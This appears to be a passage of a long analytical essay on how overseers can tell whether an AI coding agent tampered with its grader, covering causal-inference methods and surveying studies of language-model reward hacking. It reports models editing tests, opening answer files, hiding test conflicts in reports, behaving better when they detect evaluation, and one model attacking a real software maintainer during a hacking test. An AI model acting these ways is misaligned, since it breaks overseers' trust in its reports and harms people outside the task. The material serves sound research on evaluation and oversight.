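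An audit of outcomes doesn't show whether faulty tests or an altered grader made the results worse, and it gives only a range for the share of projects that training harmed. In an example by Ma and colleagues, a treatment improves the average outcome by 3 percentage points while harming 23.5% of patients.

All of this depends on the audit's protection, which involves several assumptions:

- The agent can't affect the verdict except by doing better or worse work. This is another claim about a missing arrow, and a persuasive comment in the code might sway human auditors.
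- The agent doesn't behave differently in the projects that overseers will audit. Choosing projects by lot after the work is finished makes this easy to defend, because no one knows the choice while the agent is working.
- Overseers don't train the agent on the verdicts or keep retraining until it passes. If a bad model has a 5% chance of passing an audit by luck, at least one of 20 such models will pass 64% of the time.
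- The auditors can recognise good work. Experts who share the test writers' misunderstanding will approve the same wrong code.

Overseers can test some of this by slipping work of known quality into the audit, including code with planted flaws and code with comments written to mislead the auditors. If the auditors miss a flaw, the protection has failed, but catching every flaw shows only that the audit withstands the tricks the testers thought of.

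How much this matters depends on the task. When flaws in code become apparent within a year, overseers can keep a random sample of projects and count the failures after a year. But if nobody could recognise a good result even after a year, the experts' verdict is itself a proxy, and overseers have no outcome to check it against.

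## Second dispute: whether the same episode can be run twice

Auditors can find out how often finished work is good, but not how a particular episode would have gone if the agent had acted differently. Models A and B of the coding agent differ only in a counterfactual of this kind, namely how honest work would fare if it were graded by the grader as a tampering attempt would have left it. To observe this, overseers would have to combine two actions in one episode or run the same episode twice. In medicine, no one can rerun a patient's case with a different treatment, and researchers disagree about how far the same limit applies elsewhere.

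### What ordinary experiments can settle

The statistician Philip Dawid argued in 2000 that analysts should avoid counterfactuals because nobody can test them directly. Shpitser and Pearl replied that experiments determine the probabilities of some counterfactuals, and that analysts need a theory of counterfactuals to tell which ones. Their algorithm takes a causal diagram and a counterfactual question, and either expresses the answer in terms of experimental results or shows that no such expression exists.

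The algorithm draws one copy of the diagram for each hypothetical situation in the question, lets the copies share their hidden factors, and merges any variables that must be equal. It then checks whether, among variables linked by hidden common causes, one cause would have to take two different values. If so, the question has no answer.

The grader example contains such a conflict. The result must come from honest work, the grader's state must come from a tampering attempt, and a hidden factor links the two. Without that factor, overseers could measure each part in a separate experiment and combine the measurements, which is how Pearl's formula gives its 75%.

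Some other counterfactuals are always testable. If an agent has only two actions, analysts can combine logs with an experiment to work out how, on average, the episodes in which it chose one action would have gone under the other. With three or more actions, whether they can do this depends on the diagram. Shpitser and Pearl add that experiments identify every counterfactual in a linear model, so testability also depends on what else analysts can justify assuming. The linear result does not help with the coding agent, because a grader that only passes or fails work is not linear.

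### Two versions of one action

Shpitser and Pearl considered experiments that set a variable to the same value for everything downstream of it. *Counterfactual Realizability* (Raghavan and Bareinboim, 2025) examines what experimenters could observe with finer control. Its basic constraint is that a unit can go through each causal mechanism at most once. A doctor may be able to reverse a drug's effect with an antidote, but the patient may have developed a tolerance, so a second trial is in effect a trial on a new patient. The constraint still allows an experimenter to give different values of one variable to different mechanisms, since each mechanism runs only once.

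The main example is an AI system that issues speeding tickets from traffic camera footage. Auditors suspect that it penalises certain car colours. Colour may also affect how fast a car goes, because pedestrians and other drivers react to a red car. To isolate the direct effect of colour on the ticket, the auditors need to know how often the system would ticket a car that looks red but moves as it would have if it were blue. They cannot learn this by lending drivers cars of random colours if something unrecorded, such as an obstacle in the road, affects both the speed and the video.

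The auditors can instead film a blue car and recolour it red in the footage. Within a single episode, the traffic then reacts to a blue car while the AI system reacts to a red one. This is counterfactual randomisation, and it works only if the edited pixels are the system's only source of information about the car's colour.

Experimenters can also separate what an agent intends from what it does. Bareinboim and colleagues describe interrupting an agent just before it acts, recording its choice as its intention, and then randomising the action. This is easy with a coding agent that issues commands, because a sandbox can log a command and run a different one instead.

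Raghavan and Bareinboim provide an algorithm that decides whether experimenters can sample a given counterfactual. Its inputs are the causal diagram and a list of the available interventions. It goes through the variables from causes to effects and records which value each mechanism would have to receive. It fails if one mechanism would need two different values, or if no available intervention can supply the value needed. Otherwise it carries out the interventions and returns a sample.

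A simpler test works if experimenters can make every possible intervention of this kind. They list the variables in the question and all their causes, each under the conditions the question sets for it. They can sample the counterfactual unless a variable appears under two different conditions.

Such samples can reveal discrimination that ordinary experiments miss. Raghavan and Bareinboim simulated a college that uses one model to screen applicants for admission and another to screen them for financial aid. The college wants to know whether an applicant who is admitted but refused aid would also have been refused aid if they were of another race. When the college trained its models to satisfy fairness measures based on ordinary experiments, nearly half of 1,000 simulated classifiers still discriminated by more than 5 percentage points on this counterfactual measure. The college could measure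 this directly by sending each model the applicant's CV under a different name. Classifiers trained to satisfy the counterfactual measure nearly always did.

### Splitting the coding agent's action

Overseers can do the same with the coding agent if its action reaches the grader and the task by separate routes. For each project, one copy of the agent works honestly on the task while another tries to edit the grader. The overseers then score the honest work with the grader as the second copy left it. Each project involves only one attempt to edit the grader and one scoring of the work, so no mechanism runs twice.

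The pass rate in these split episodes is the disputed quantity, which is 50% in model A and 100% in model B. A single failure would therefore refute model B, and ten passes in a row would have only a 1 in 1,024 chance under model A.

The split depends on several assumptions about the system:

- *The two routes are separate.* Suppose a program reads the agent's first command and then unlocks either the project's files or the grader's, but never both. A split episode would need this program to do two things at once. Overseers could remove the program, but they would then be studying a different system.
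- *Each half affects only its own part.* The editing attempt must not change the result except through the grader, and honest work must not change the grader. An attempt that also deleted project files or used up a shared time limit would violate this.
- *Both copies face the same hidden factor.* They do if the factor is a feature of the project. But perhaps the agent happens to understand the code well in some runs, which helps it both to repair the code and to break into the grader. If the two copies made their random choices separately, the link would be lost, and the overseers would measure 75% in both models.

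Overseers can also use split episodes to test the cross-world independence assumption, which ordinary trials cannot do. They record whether the second copy's edit succeeded but score the honest work with a clean grader. If the assumption holds, honest work passes equally often whether or not the edit succeeded. Honest work passes only where the edit succeeded in model A and only where the edit failed in model B, so the test would refute the assumption in both.

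Yang and Bareinboim, in *A Hierarchy of Graphical Models for Counterfactual Inferences*, distinguish independence assumptions that experiments could refute in this way from those that they could not. An assumption about the states the same grader would have been in after a tampering attempt *and* after honest work is of the second kind. Analysts who want to estimate only the effect through the grader do not need that assumption.

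James Robins and Thomas Richardson arrived at split experiments differently, through separable effects, which depend on changing only one component of a treatment. For example, a cigarette filter that removed all the tar and nothing else would let researchers study the effects of smoking without tar. *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2020) develops this idea into a complete theory of direct and indirect effects that doesn't refer to nested counterfactuals and makes claims that future trials can test. It also proves that this approach and the nested-counterfactual approach are closely connected under a common type of structural model.

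For the coding agent, both approaches lead to the same split episodes and the same pass rate. They differ when the split is impossible, as with the program that unlocks only one set of files. In Pearl's approach, the honest agent's gain from an altered grader still has a definite value, although overseers cannot measure it. Robins and Richardson's approach leaves the effect undefined until someone specifies which components of the action could be separated. This requirement is useful to overseers, who have to decide what they would change. But the formal definition of a tampering incentive uses the nested counterfactual, so it applies even to systems that nobody can split.

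### A limit on what any experiment can identify

Some counterfactuals cannot be identified from experimental data, however finely experimenters can split an action. Yang and Bareinboim define a level between doing and imagining that contains everything experimenters could sample with unlimited counterfactual randomisation. In *Causal Identification from Counterfactual Data*, Raghavan and Bareinboim (2026) prove that no counterfactual beyond this level is identifiable from data experimenters could collect, whatever the causal diagram. Calculating one exactly would require assumptions beyond the diagram.

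Lower levels have no such barrier. Under some diagrams, for example, analysts can calculate the effect of an intervention from logs alone. The barrier arises because a counterfactual beyond the limit involves two values of one variable in the same unit. Both values depend on that variable's own hidden factors, so analysts cannot treat them as independent, and experimenters can never collect data that contain both.

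The data overseers can collect cannot identify the probability that tampering caused a given pass. That probability depends on both the result with tampering, which the log contains, and the result honest work would have produced in the same episode. Splitting the action into parts does not help, because the same scoring step would still have to run under both conditions.

The theorem still allows exact answers in special cases. Adding the assumption of monotonicity to the diagram, for example, identifies the probability. Raghavan and Bareinboim also assume that every combination of values has some chance of occurring. That assumption excludes Tian and Pearl's lawsuit, where the data determined the answer because one probability was exactly zero.

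Where exact answers are impossible, recording the agent's intentions can narrow the range of possible answers, provided the agent has at least three actions. Suppose a coding agent can work honestly, tamper with the grader or search for a leaked solution. In 100 logged episodes, it works honestly in 30 and passes 15, tampers in 40 and passes 36, and searches in 30. When overseers force honest work in a separate set of episodes, 50% pass.

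Fifteen of those 50 passes belong to episodes in which the agent would have worked honestly anyway. The other 35 are split in an unknown proportion between the 40 tampering episodes and the 30 searching ones, so between 5 and 35 belong to the tampering episodes. The share of tampered passes that would have failed with honest work could therefore be anywhere from 3% to 97%.

Suppose the overseers interrupt the agent, record that it intends to tamper, and make it work honestly instead. If half of these episodes pass, honest work would have passed in 20 of the 40 tampering episodes. Tampering failed in at most 4 of those 20, so the range narrows to between 44% and 56%.

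With two actions, the extra recording adds nothing, as an example in the 2026 paper illustrates. An officer in an addiction programme sends 85% of participants to counselling. Of those not sent, 35% recover, and a trial shows that 60.5% of all participants would recover if nobody received counselling. The share of the counselled who would have recovered without it is therefore

$$\frac{0.605 - 0.15 \times 0.35}{0.85} = 0.65$$

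When the officer records each intention before the treatment is fixed, the result is also 65%. The paper's general formula for the range from ordinary data leaves out this calculation and gives a range of 54% to 71%. When there are only two actions, this makes counterfactual data look more useful than they are.

### Restoring a saved episode

The limit theorem depends on the constraint that each unit goes through each mechanism only once. Raghavan and Bareinboim apply this constraint to the real world and exclude simulated environments whose full model is known. Yang and Bareinboim note that anyone who knows the full model can compute every counterfactual. Overseers seldom understand a neural network well enough to write down its functions, but they can save its state, run it, restore the state and run it again.

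If a saved state captures everything that matters, overseers can easily measure the disputed quantities. They save a project before the agent starts, let the agent try to edit the grader, and note whether the edit succeeds. They then restore the project, put the grader in the state the attempt produced, and have the agent work honestly. This gives the nested counterfactual without splitting the action. To find out whether tampering caused a particular pass, they restore the episode to the moment before the edit, make the agent work honestly, and see whether it fails. They can repeat this for every tampered pass and count the failures, which gives a single number instead of a range.

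Many systems contain parts that overseers cannot restore. A human rater who has graded one version of the work remembers it when the second version arrives, and a different rater would be a different unit. On a live network, web pages change and other users affect how fast a server responds. Overseers can record the network's replies and play them back, but only for requests that the agent made the first time. An agent that works honestly may request pages that the tampering agent did not.

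Hidden state also exists inside computers. The system clock, leftover files and the order in which a graphics chip adds up numbers can all affect a run, and a saved state may leave them out. Overseers can look for such factors by restoring the same state several times and repeating the same action. If the results vary, something is missing from the saved state. They have to run this test on both honest work and tampering, because a missing factor may affect only one of the two. Even if every re-run gives the same result, something may have changed between the original episode and the first re-run, such as a software update.

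### What it means to share randomness

Language models usually choose their words at random, so overseers who re-run an episode also have to account for chance. A computer generates its random numbers from a starting value called a *seed*, and the same program with the same seed and inputs produces the same output. Keeping the seed fixed while changing the agent's action is not enough to control for chance, because the seed fixes only the random numbers, and the program determines how they are used.

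Suppose the grader is a language model. On one project, it passes honest work 40% of the time, and 60% of the time if the agent adds a note meant to manipulate it. The seed supplies a random number between 0 and 1, which the program turns into a verdict. One program might pass the work whenever the number is below the probability of a pass. Another might choose the more likely verdict whenever the number is below that verdict's probability, and the other verdict otherwise. Both programs pass honest work 40% of the time and manipulated work 60% of the time, so no test of these rates could tell them apart.

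| How the program uses random numbers | Share of tampered passes that honest work would have failed |
|---|---|
| The same number in both runs, with "pass" listed first | 33% |
| The same number in both runs, with the likelier verdict listed first | 100% |
| Unrelated numbers in the two runs | 60% |

With "pass" listed first, a number below 0.4 gives a pass in both versions, and a number between 0.4 and 0.6 gives a pass only in the manipulated one. With the more likely verdict listed first, every number below 0.6 gives a pass in the manipulated version and a fail in the honest one. These results, 33% and 100%, are the two ends of the range that Tian and Pearl's formula gives for the same pass rates.

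The third row can occur even when both runs start from the same seed. An agent that works honestly may write thousands of words before the grader gives its verdict, while one that tampers may write only a few hundred. The grader then receives a different random number in each run, unless the overseers seed it separately.

Oberst and Sontag (2019) proposed a rule for linking the two runs when outcomes fall into categories. The program adds random noise to the logarithm of each option's probability and picks the option with the highest total, using the same noise in both runs. The outcome then changes only if the new action makes some other outcome more likely relative to the original one, a condition Lally and colleagues also assume. In the grader example the rule gives 33%, because the note makes a pass more likely and so can never turn a pass into a fail. Later researchers have used the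 same method to generate what a language model would have written if its input or internals had been changed.

The rule is sensible, but the pass rates do not require it, and *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* describes such choices as arbitrary. *What is a good matching of probability measures?* (2025) makes the same point about a patient, Alice, who recovered after receiving a treatment in a trial. No experiment can show whether she would have recovered without it, so any answer depends on how analysts choose to pair actual outcomes with hypothetical ones.

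Unlike Alice, the grader's program uses its random numbers in a particular way, so re-running it with the same number gives a correct answer for that program. But an engineer could change that answer from 33% to 100% by reordering the program's list of verdicts, without changing how lenient the grader is or how easy it is to manipulate. It would be unreasonable to blame or excuse the agent on that basis.

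Overseers can avoid having to match random numbers between runs by restoring the project many times with a new seed each time. They would find that honest work passes on this project 40% of the time. This is the probability that honest work would pass, and it doesn't show whether honest work would have passed on the occasion in question. In models A and B, the two questions have the same answer, because the hidden factor belongs to the project and re-running the same action always gives the same result. The 40% is also more useful for judging how much an agent could gain by tampering, because an agent can learn which projects have a weak grader but cannot learn to predict a fresh random number.

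## Third dispute: whether tests show what an agent does outside them

Even a perfect re-run shows only what an agent does in episodes that overseers set up. Overseers also want to know how it will act in ordinary use, where the tasks and instructions differ and it may not believe that anyone is testing it. Most of the evidence now comes from experiments on language models. Denison and colleagues showed in 2024 that these models can tamper with their reward under constructed conditions, and later studies have measured how often models exploit a flawed test and what makes them more likely to do so. Researchers disagree about how to interpret the results. A model may edit a test to get the reward or because it misunderstood its users, and a model that behaves well may do so only because it recognises that it is being tested.

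### Exploits that software can verify

Many studies rely on people or other models to read transcripts and decide whether a model cheated. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) instead planted the exploits themselves and used software to record every use of them. They gave models text games such as Wordle, along with a mock file system. Some files held the answer or the game's code, which contained a bug. In two-player games, other files let a model read or alter its opponent's instructions.

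In tests of 12 models on 21 games, the average rate across four kinds of exploit was 17% of runs, but a single model's rate varied widely from one kind to another. GLM-5.1 read its opponent's instructions in 60% of runs but opened the file with the answer in only 10%. Grok 4.1 Fast opened the answer in 56% and never altered its opponent's instructions. GPT-5.4 never opened the answer but exploited the buggy code in 28% of runs, so overseers who had tested only whether models opened the answer would have cleared it.

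In further experiments with five models and three puzzles, Roth and colleagues varied one factor at a time and measured how the models' behaviour changed. Most models exploited more when the puzzles were harder. An explicit ban made every model exploit less, but did not stop them from exploiting altogether. Telling models that they would be replaced by another model if they failed made little difference, though the Claude and Gemini models exploited less.

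One of their findings is harder to interpret. In series of ten Wordle games with memory carried over between games, a model that had opened the answer file once almost always did so again, and Roth and colleagues call hacking addictive. But the models chose when to start, and a model that has opened the file remembers where it is. That memory would produce the same pattern even if using one exploit had no effect on the model's inclination to use another. Experimenters could separate the two explanations by telling every model where the file is and randomly choosing which ones can open it in the first game.

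Software of this kind verifies what a model did but not why, so it counts a model as a hacker even if the model came across the answer while opening every file to be thorough.

In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) built a task in which a computer can check the goal as well. The model has to combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target, and write it into a small program that comes with its own test. The observed reward depends on whether the test passes. The intended reward, which the model never receives, depends on whether the expression solves the original problem. Because the model can alter both the problem and the test, the two rewards can differ during training, and overseers can see exactly when they do.

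To study where cheating comes from, Khalifa and colleagues trained eight models directly on the observed reward, and only two learned to cheat. They then had the other six imitate about 15,600 solutions by a stronger model before reward training. A filter had kept every solution that passed the test, including the roughly 1.2% that cheated. After this imitation step, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B cheated in 80% to 90% of episodes at their peak during reward training, although Llama-3.1-8B still did not cheat.

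The imitation stage changed more than the models' exposure to cheating, so Khalifa and colleagues also fixed the number of examples at 2,000 and varied only the share that cheated, from 5% to 10% and 20%. In all three models they tried, cheating was slowest to rise at 5%, and in two of them it also levelled off at a lower rate. More cheating in the examples therefore causes models to cheat earlier under reward, and causes some to cheat more.

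The examples may also affect how a model cheats. Qwen2.5-7B, which had seen them, nearly always altered the test. Qwen2.5-3B, which had learned from reward alone, instead changed the problem into one it could solve. Khalifa and colleagues attribute the difference to the examples, though the two models also differ in size. If the examples are the cause, models trained on the same reward can exploit it differently because of what they learned earlier, and overseers cannot infer the method from the rewards.

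### Wanting the reward or misreading the instructions

Some benchmarks make cheating easy to count by making honest success impossible. ImpossibleBench, which Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini introduced in 2025, consists of programming tasks whose tests contradict the specification. A model can pass only by violating the specification or changing the tests, and an honest model would report the contradiction. Gomez (2026) notes in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* that frontier models exploited these tasks up to 76% of the time. But the user in such a task has asked for two incompatible things, and a model may choose the wrong one while trying to do what the user wants.

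Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, used the same idea to test theories from criminology. They wrote 20 small tasks, each with five tests, one of which contradicted the specification. They told the model to follow the specification and leave the test file alone, but also that its work would be accepted only if it passed every test. They varied the pressure (none, a history of criticised failures, or a threat of shutdown) and whether they included a note that a human auditor would review every file change. Each model did each task once under each of the six combinations, for 120 episodes per model. The last two columns of the table cover only the episodes in which a model cheated.

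| Model | Episodes with cheating | Explained the conflict clearly to the user | Recognised the conflict and did not disclose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | – | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | – | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 103 | 18% | 31% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 83 | 36% | 19% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78 | 29% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 120 | 0% | 82% |
| Kimi K3 | 83 | 84% | 0% |

In the five models of the planned experiment (all but Gemini and Kimi), pressure raised the odds of cheating by 76% and the auditor's note lowered them by 40%. Neither effect remained statistically significant after correcting for testing several hypotheses. In an unplanned analysis of the three models that cheated, a history of criticised failures raised the cheating rate from 68% to 86%, but the threat of shutdown left it almost unchanged at 67%, which may explain why the overall result for pressure was weak.

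Changing the instructions had a much larger effect. Ozer and Nti added a statement that the specification takes priority over any test that contradicts it, and that reporting the conflict is an acceptable outcome. None of the seven models cheated in the 280 episodes with this clarification. Without it, the five models that cheated did so in 88% of the matching episodes.

This is good evidence that unclear instructions contributed to the cheating, but the clarification both told the models what their users wanted and gave them an honest way to succeed. A model that cared only about acceptance would also stop cheating if it believed a report would be accepted. To separate the two explanations, experimenters could tell models that the specification takes priority but the grader will still reject any work with a failing test. A model that had merely misread its users would then work honestly,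 while one that wanted to pass would keep cheating. Højmark and colleagues created a similar conflict between user and grader.

Ozer and Nti also looked for evidence of intent in what the models wrote. In 97% of the 467 episodes with cheating, the model recognised in its reasoning that the test and the specification conflicted. But a model that was unsure which instruction took priority would also have recognised the conflict. The stronger evidence is that in 34% of these episodes the model called its own approach a hack or cheating, and in 35% it considered whether a grader or reviewer would notice. A model that thinks it is doing what its users want has little reason to do either.

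The models' reports to the user support different interpretations. Kimi K3 usually broke the specification openly and asked the team to correct the test, which fits a model trying to satisfy conflicting instructions. Gemini 3.6 Flash never explained the conflict, and about half of its reports stated or implied that its code followed the specification. Yet Gemini also stopped cheating once the instructions were clear, so its earlier concealment does not show that it would break an explicit rule to pass a test.

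Asking models directly is less informative. GPT-5.6 Sol chose the honest option in all 200 hypothetical dilemmas that Ozer and Nti gave it, and then cheated in 86% of the coding episodes. Answers also depend on what came earlier in the conversation. When models chose between smaller sums of money now and larger ones later, a sentence about pressure made them 2.8 times as impatient in a fresh conversation, but 12.6 times as impatient when it followed an earlier set of answers. Ozer and Nti infer that a model takes a repeated question as a request for a different answer. An experimenter who questions a model before and after some change in the same conversation may therefore measure the effect of asking twice.

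Gomez's own experiment tested whether models cheat less when they can report a faulty test. It used nine programming problems whose checkers reject some valid solutions or contain wrong data. Eight models worked on them with or without a tool for reporting defects, and with or without a written policy against gaming the tests.

| | No policy | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| No reporting tool | 23.6% | 9.7% |
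| Reporting tool | 15.0% | 5.3% |

The figures are the shares of episodes in which models hacked. With both measures in place, six of the eight models stopped hacking completely, and the share of problems solved did not measurably change. On nine other problems with sound checkers, the models hardly hacked. But according to the tool's description, reporting is always preferable to gaming the tests, so the tool provided guidance as well as a new option. Gomez acknowledges that the experiment cannot separate their effects.

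Two details of the study make it harder to infer intent. Gomez counted every edit to a test file as hacking, but in 70 of the 95 episodes with such an edit, the model also submitted a correct solution. Since the checkers really were faulty, some of these edits may have been attempts to repair them. Models also often didn't report defects they had noticed. They raised a concern about the tests in their reasoning or code comments in 44% of episodes, but in their submitted answers in only 12%. A model that leaves something out of its report may therefore be doing so out of habit rather than to hide it. This weakens the case against Gemini 3.6 Flash, except where it misdescribed its code.

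The four-cell payoff test requires changing whether cheating is rewarded while keeping the instructions fixed, which none of these experiments did. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) come closest in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*. They trained a coding model on a test suite with three known loopholes until it cheated in about 40% of its answers. They then made several copies and continued training each under a different reward, without telling the model. When they closed two of the loopholes, 85% to 91% of the remaining cheating used the third. When they rewarded only correct solutions, cheating fell to 3%.

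These are mechanism interventions, and the model's policy changed with the reward. The instructions stayed the same, so confusion about them cannot easily explain the change. As in CoinRun, though, this is evidence about the training process, not about the finished model's aim.

Beigi and colleagues also switched one copy back to the flawed test suite after 80 steps of training on correct solutions. Frequent cheating, which had originally taken 164 steps to develop, returned in 22. A test just before the switch would have shown that the model almost never cheated, but not how little training it would take for frequent cheating to return.

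### Evidence from inside the model

Each layer of a language model produces a long list of numbers, called *activations*, as the model reads and writes. Researchers can average the activations for two kinds of text and subtract one average from the other to get a *direction*, which they take to represent whatever distinguishes the two kinds. Adding this direction to the model's activations, or subtracting it from them, while the model works is called *steering*. Steering lets researchers experiment on the agent's internal state, whereas the studies above changed only what the agent read or what its training rewarded.

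Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad*, asked whether the sense that a task is going badly leads models to cheat. They had models write stories in which everyday tasks, such as tuning a piano or recovering lost data, went well or badly. None of the stories involved cheating. The researchers then computed a direction from the difference in the models' internal activity between the two kinds of story. When the model Qwen3.6-27B worked on impossible coding tasks, activity along this direction rose over the ten turns before it cheated, but barely rose in runs without cheating.

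The rise does not reliably warn of cheating, because nearly three quarters of the runs without cheating also reached, at some point, the level at which other runs began to cheat. The researchers also only observed the rise, so something else, such as the model's growing certainty that the tests were impossible, might have caused both the rise and the cheating.

Steering addresses that doubt. On one task, subtracting a moderate amount of the direction reduced Qwen's cheating from 97% of runs to 39%, while a random direction made no difference. On another task, adding the same amount raised cheating from 41% to 87%. So changing the state changes the rate of cheating, at least in this model. But the steering doses were about ten times as large as the natural rise, so the results do not establish how much of the cheating in ordinary runs is due to the state.

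The largest dose eliminated cheating because the model no longer registered that it was failing. In 13 of 20 runs, it repeatedly reported that a test had passed immediately after receiving a message that the test had failed. An overseer who looked only at the rate of cheating would have counted this as the best result.

Under moderate steering, the model still recognised that the tests were impossible but kept submitting honest fixes for longer. This result is harder to interpret. The model may have become more patient without valuing honesty more or caring less about passing, so the result identifies a cause of cheating but not the aim behind it.

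Any such conclusion also depends on what the direction represents, and the stories used to produce it are not enough to determine that. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues split the direction into a part that overlaps with emotions such as desperation and shame, and a remainder more related to the task. Steering with the emotional part alone cut cheating from 97% to 33%, while steering with the remainder cut it only to 70%. So the name "going badly" may describe the part with the smaller effect on cheating. Even steering with an apparently unrelated direction, for nostalgia, reduced cheating to 83%.

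Results for the direction also differed in other models. In GPT-OSS-20B, subtracting it reduced cheating, but activation along it was as high in runs that failed honestly as in runs with cheating. In Gemma-4-31B, steering worked on the impossible coding tasks but had no effect on a business task with ambiguous rules about whether the model could open a competitor's work. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues suggest that the state drives only cheating that the model recognises as cheating. If so, steering might work as a test for intent, but the suggestion rests on one task in one model.

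Beigi and colleagues looked for something closer to knowledge of the loophole. They showed their model fixed pairs of a task and a solution, and recorded its activations just before it assessed each solution. Two other language models scored the assessments for three abilities: judging whether the solution is correct, predicting whether it will pass the tests, and explaining how it exploits a gap between correctness and passing. For each ability, they computed a direction from the difference in activations between high-scoring and low-scoring cases.

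Removing all three directions reduced cheating by 26 percentage points, more than removing random directions or ones built from shuffled labels. Coding accuracy without a test suite to exploit hardly changed, at 59% compared with 61%. But the model also had more ordinary failures on the flawed tests and produced fewer partly correct solutions that passed them. Beigi and colleagues therefore conclude that the directions affect how the model tries to satisfy an evaluator in general, and they do not present removing them as a fix without side effects.

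The labels are also a weak point, because they come from what the model writes when someone asks it about a solution. A direction that separates good explanations of a loophole from poor ones may represent skill at explaining or attention to tests, as well as any readiness to exploit them. The controls make it unlikely that removing an arbitrary direction would have had the same effect, but they can't show which of these the direction represents.

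### When the model recognises the test

A test can change the behaviour it measures if the model recognises that it is being tested. Ozer and Nti found a related effect with their auditor's note. Kimi K3 cheated in 95% of episodes without the note and 43% with it, while GPT-5.6 Sol's rate fell from 97% to 75%. The note had no effect on DeepSeek or Qwen. For some models, then, cheating rates measured under announced supervision would badly underestimate cheating without it.

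When a model can recognise tests, overseers can infer less from its good results. Suppose a model recognises 90% of test episodes as tests and misbehaves in 1% of all test episodes. All of the misbehaviour could occur in the 10% of episodes it doesn't recognise, which would make the rate in those episodes 10%. If they resemble ordinary use, overseers should expect a 10% rate in ordinary use too. If the model recognises every test, its good conduct in tests puts no limit on what it does elsewhere. Similarly, Bellot and colleagues' bounds rule out nothing about a writable grader if overseers always keep the grader locked.

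An agent can also behave worse because it believes a situation is artificial. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) reports that the model attacked real people outside the test by trying to get malicious code into a software project, though it caused no real-world harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) adds that the model took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, with internet access on and the usual cyber safeguards off. Mythos 5 had written that the project's maintainer was a simulated part of the exercise. If it believed this, the attack might reflect a factual mistake rather than a willingness to harm anyone.

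Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested that explanation with replays. They took the summary the model was working from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They let the model continue in a simulation and, separately, asked it about the maintainer and the limits of its task. With about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of scope, but even with all 16 it attacked in every run. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in three of 25 runs.

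The replays identify the average effect of information on the model's conduct in a simulation. They do not show what would have happened in the original incident, because a summary is not a complete saved state. They do rule out a simple lack of information as the reason for the attacks. It is harder to tell whether the model believed the information while it worked. Asking it directly draws its attention to the maintainer, and it may never have considered the matter during the task. Models that attacked in the replays mentioned harm to real people or systems in their reasoning in only 11% to 57% of attacking runs, depending on the model.

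Järviniemi and colleagues think it likely that Mythos 5 engaged in "motivated reasoning". When they asked whether the maintainer was real, it gave more invalid arguments than any other model they tested, including less capable ones, so a lack of ability does not explain them. All the clearly invalid arguments they found favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which allowed the attack to continue. An honestly confused model should make mistakes in both directions. But the maintainer was real, so weak arguments that he was real may have been harder to notice. Anthropic found a similar bias in other incidents, in which Claude tended to disregard or misinterpret evidence that it was on the real internet. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that the cause is training that favours finishing the task, but they concede that their evidence for this is indirect.

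They also ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges and counted how often each tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in 1% or less, and Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never did.

The low rates have different explanations. When GPT-5.5 held back, it mostly cited practical obstacles, so it might attack where doing so is easier. The newer Claude models mostly cited harm or the limits of the task, but they also suspected far more often that someone was testing their alignment. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore cannot say with confidence whether the newer models are better behaved or better at recognising tests. The high rate for GPT-6 Astra is also hard to interpret, because in 89% of runs the model stated in its reasoning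 that the results of its commands were fabricated, and it might act differently if it thought they were genuine.

Overseers can't simply discard the episodes that a model recognises as tests, because they can't observe recognition directly. Mythos 5's reasoning mentioned a possible alignment test in 2% of runs, but when researchers asked afterwards, its answers named alignment testing as a purpose in 45%. The 2% leaves out any suspicions the model didn't write down, and the 45% may include some that the question prompted.

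Given these difficulties, Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad conduct as important evidence even when the model suspects a simulation. This seems right, because Mythos 5 described its targets as simulated when they were real, so a model's belief that it is in a simulation does not ensure that its attack is harmless. Good conduct by a model that suspects a test deserves less weight, because a badly aligned model could also behave well for that reason.

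Developers still have to decide whether a model is safe enough to use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues, partly based on experience with earlier models, that severe misalignment that is both unknown and pervasive is very unlikely in the company's models. This use of past experience assumes that the new models resemble the earlier ones in the relevant ways, which tests on the earlier ones cannot establish. The report lists as a limitation that models may recognise evaluations more often than Anthropic believes.

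METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but made no redactions. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was indeed low as of July 2026, mainly because the models had limited capabilities, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

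An argument from limited capabilities avoids part of the transfer problem, since a model that cannot cause a catastrophe will not cause one, whatever its goals. But the argument must be made again for each more capable model, and it depends on tests that reveal everything a model can do. Jurkovic and colleagues were also not confident that the methods behind the assessment would detect a higher risk if there were one, which weakens a finding of low risk as evidence that the risk is low.
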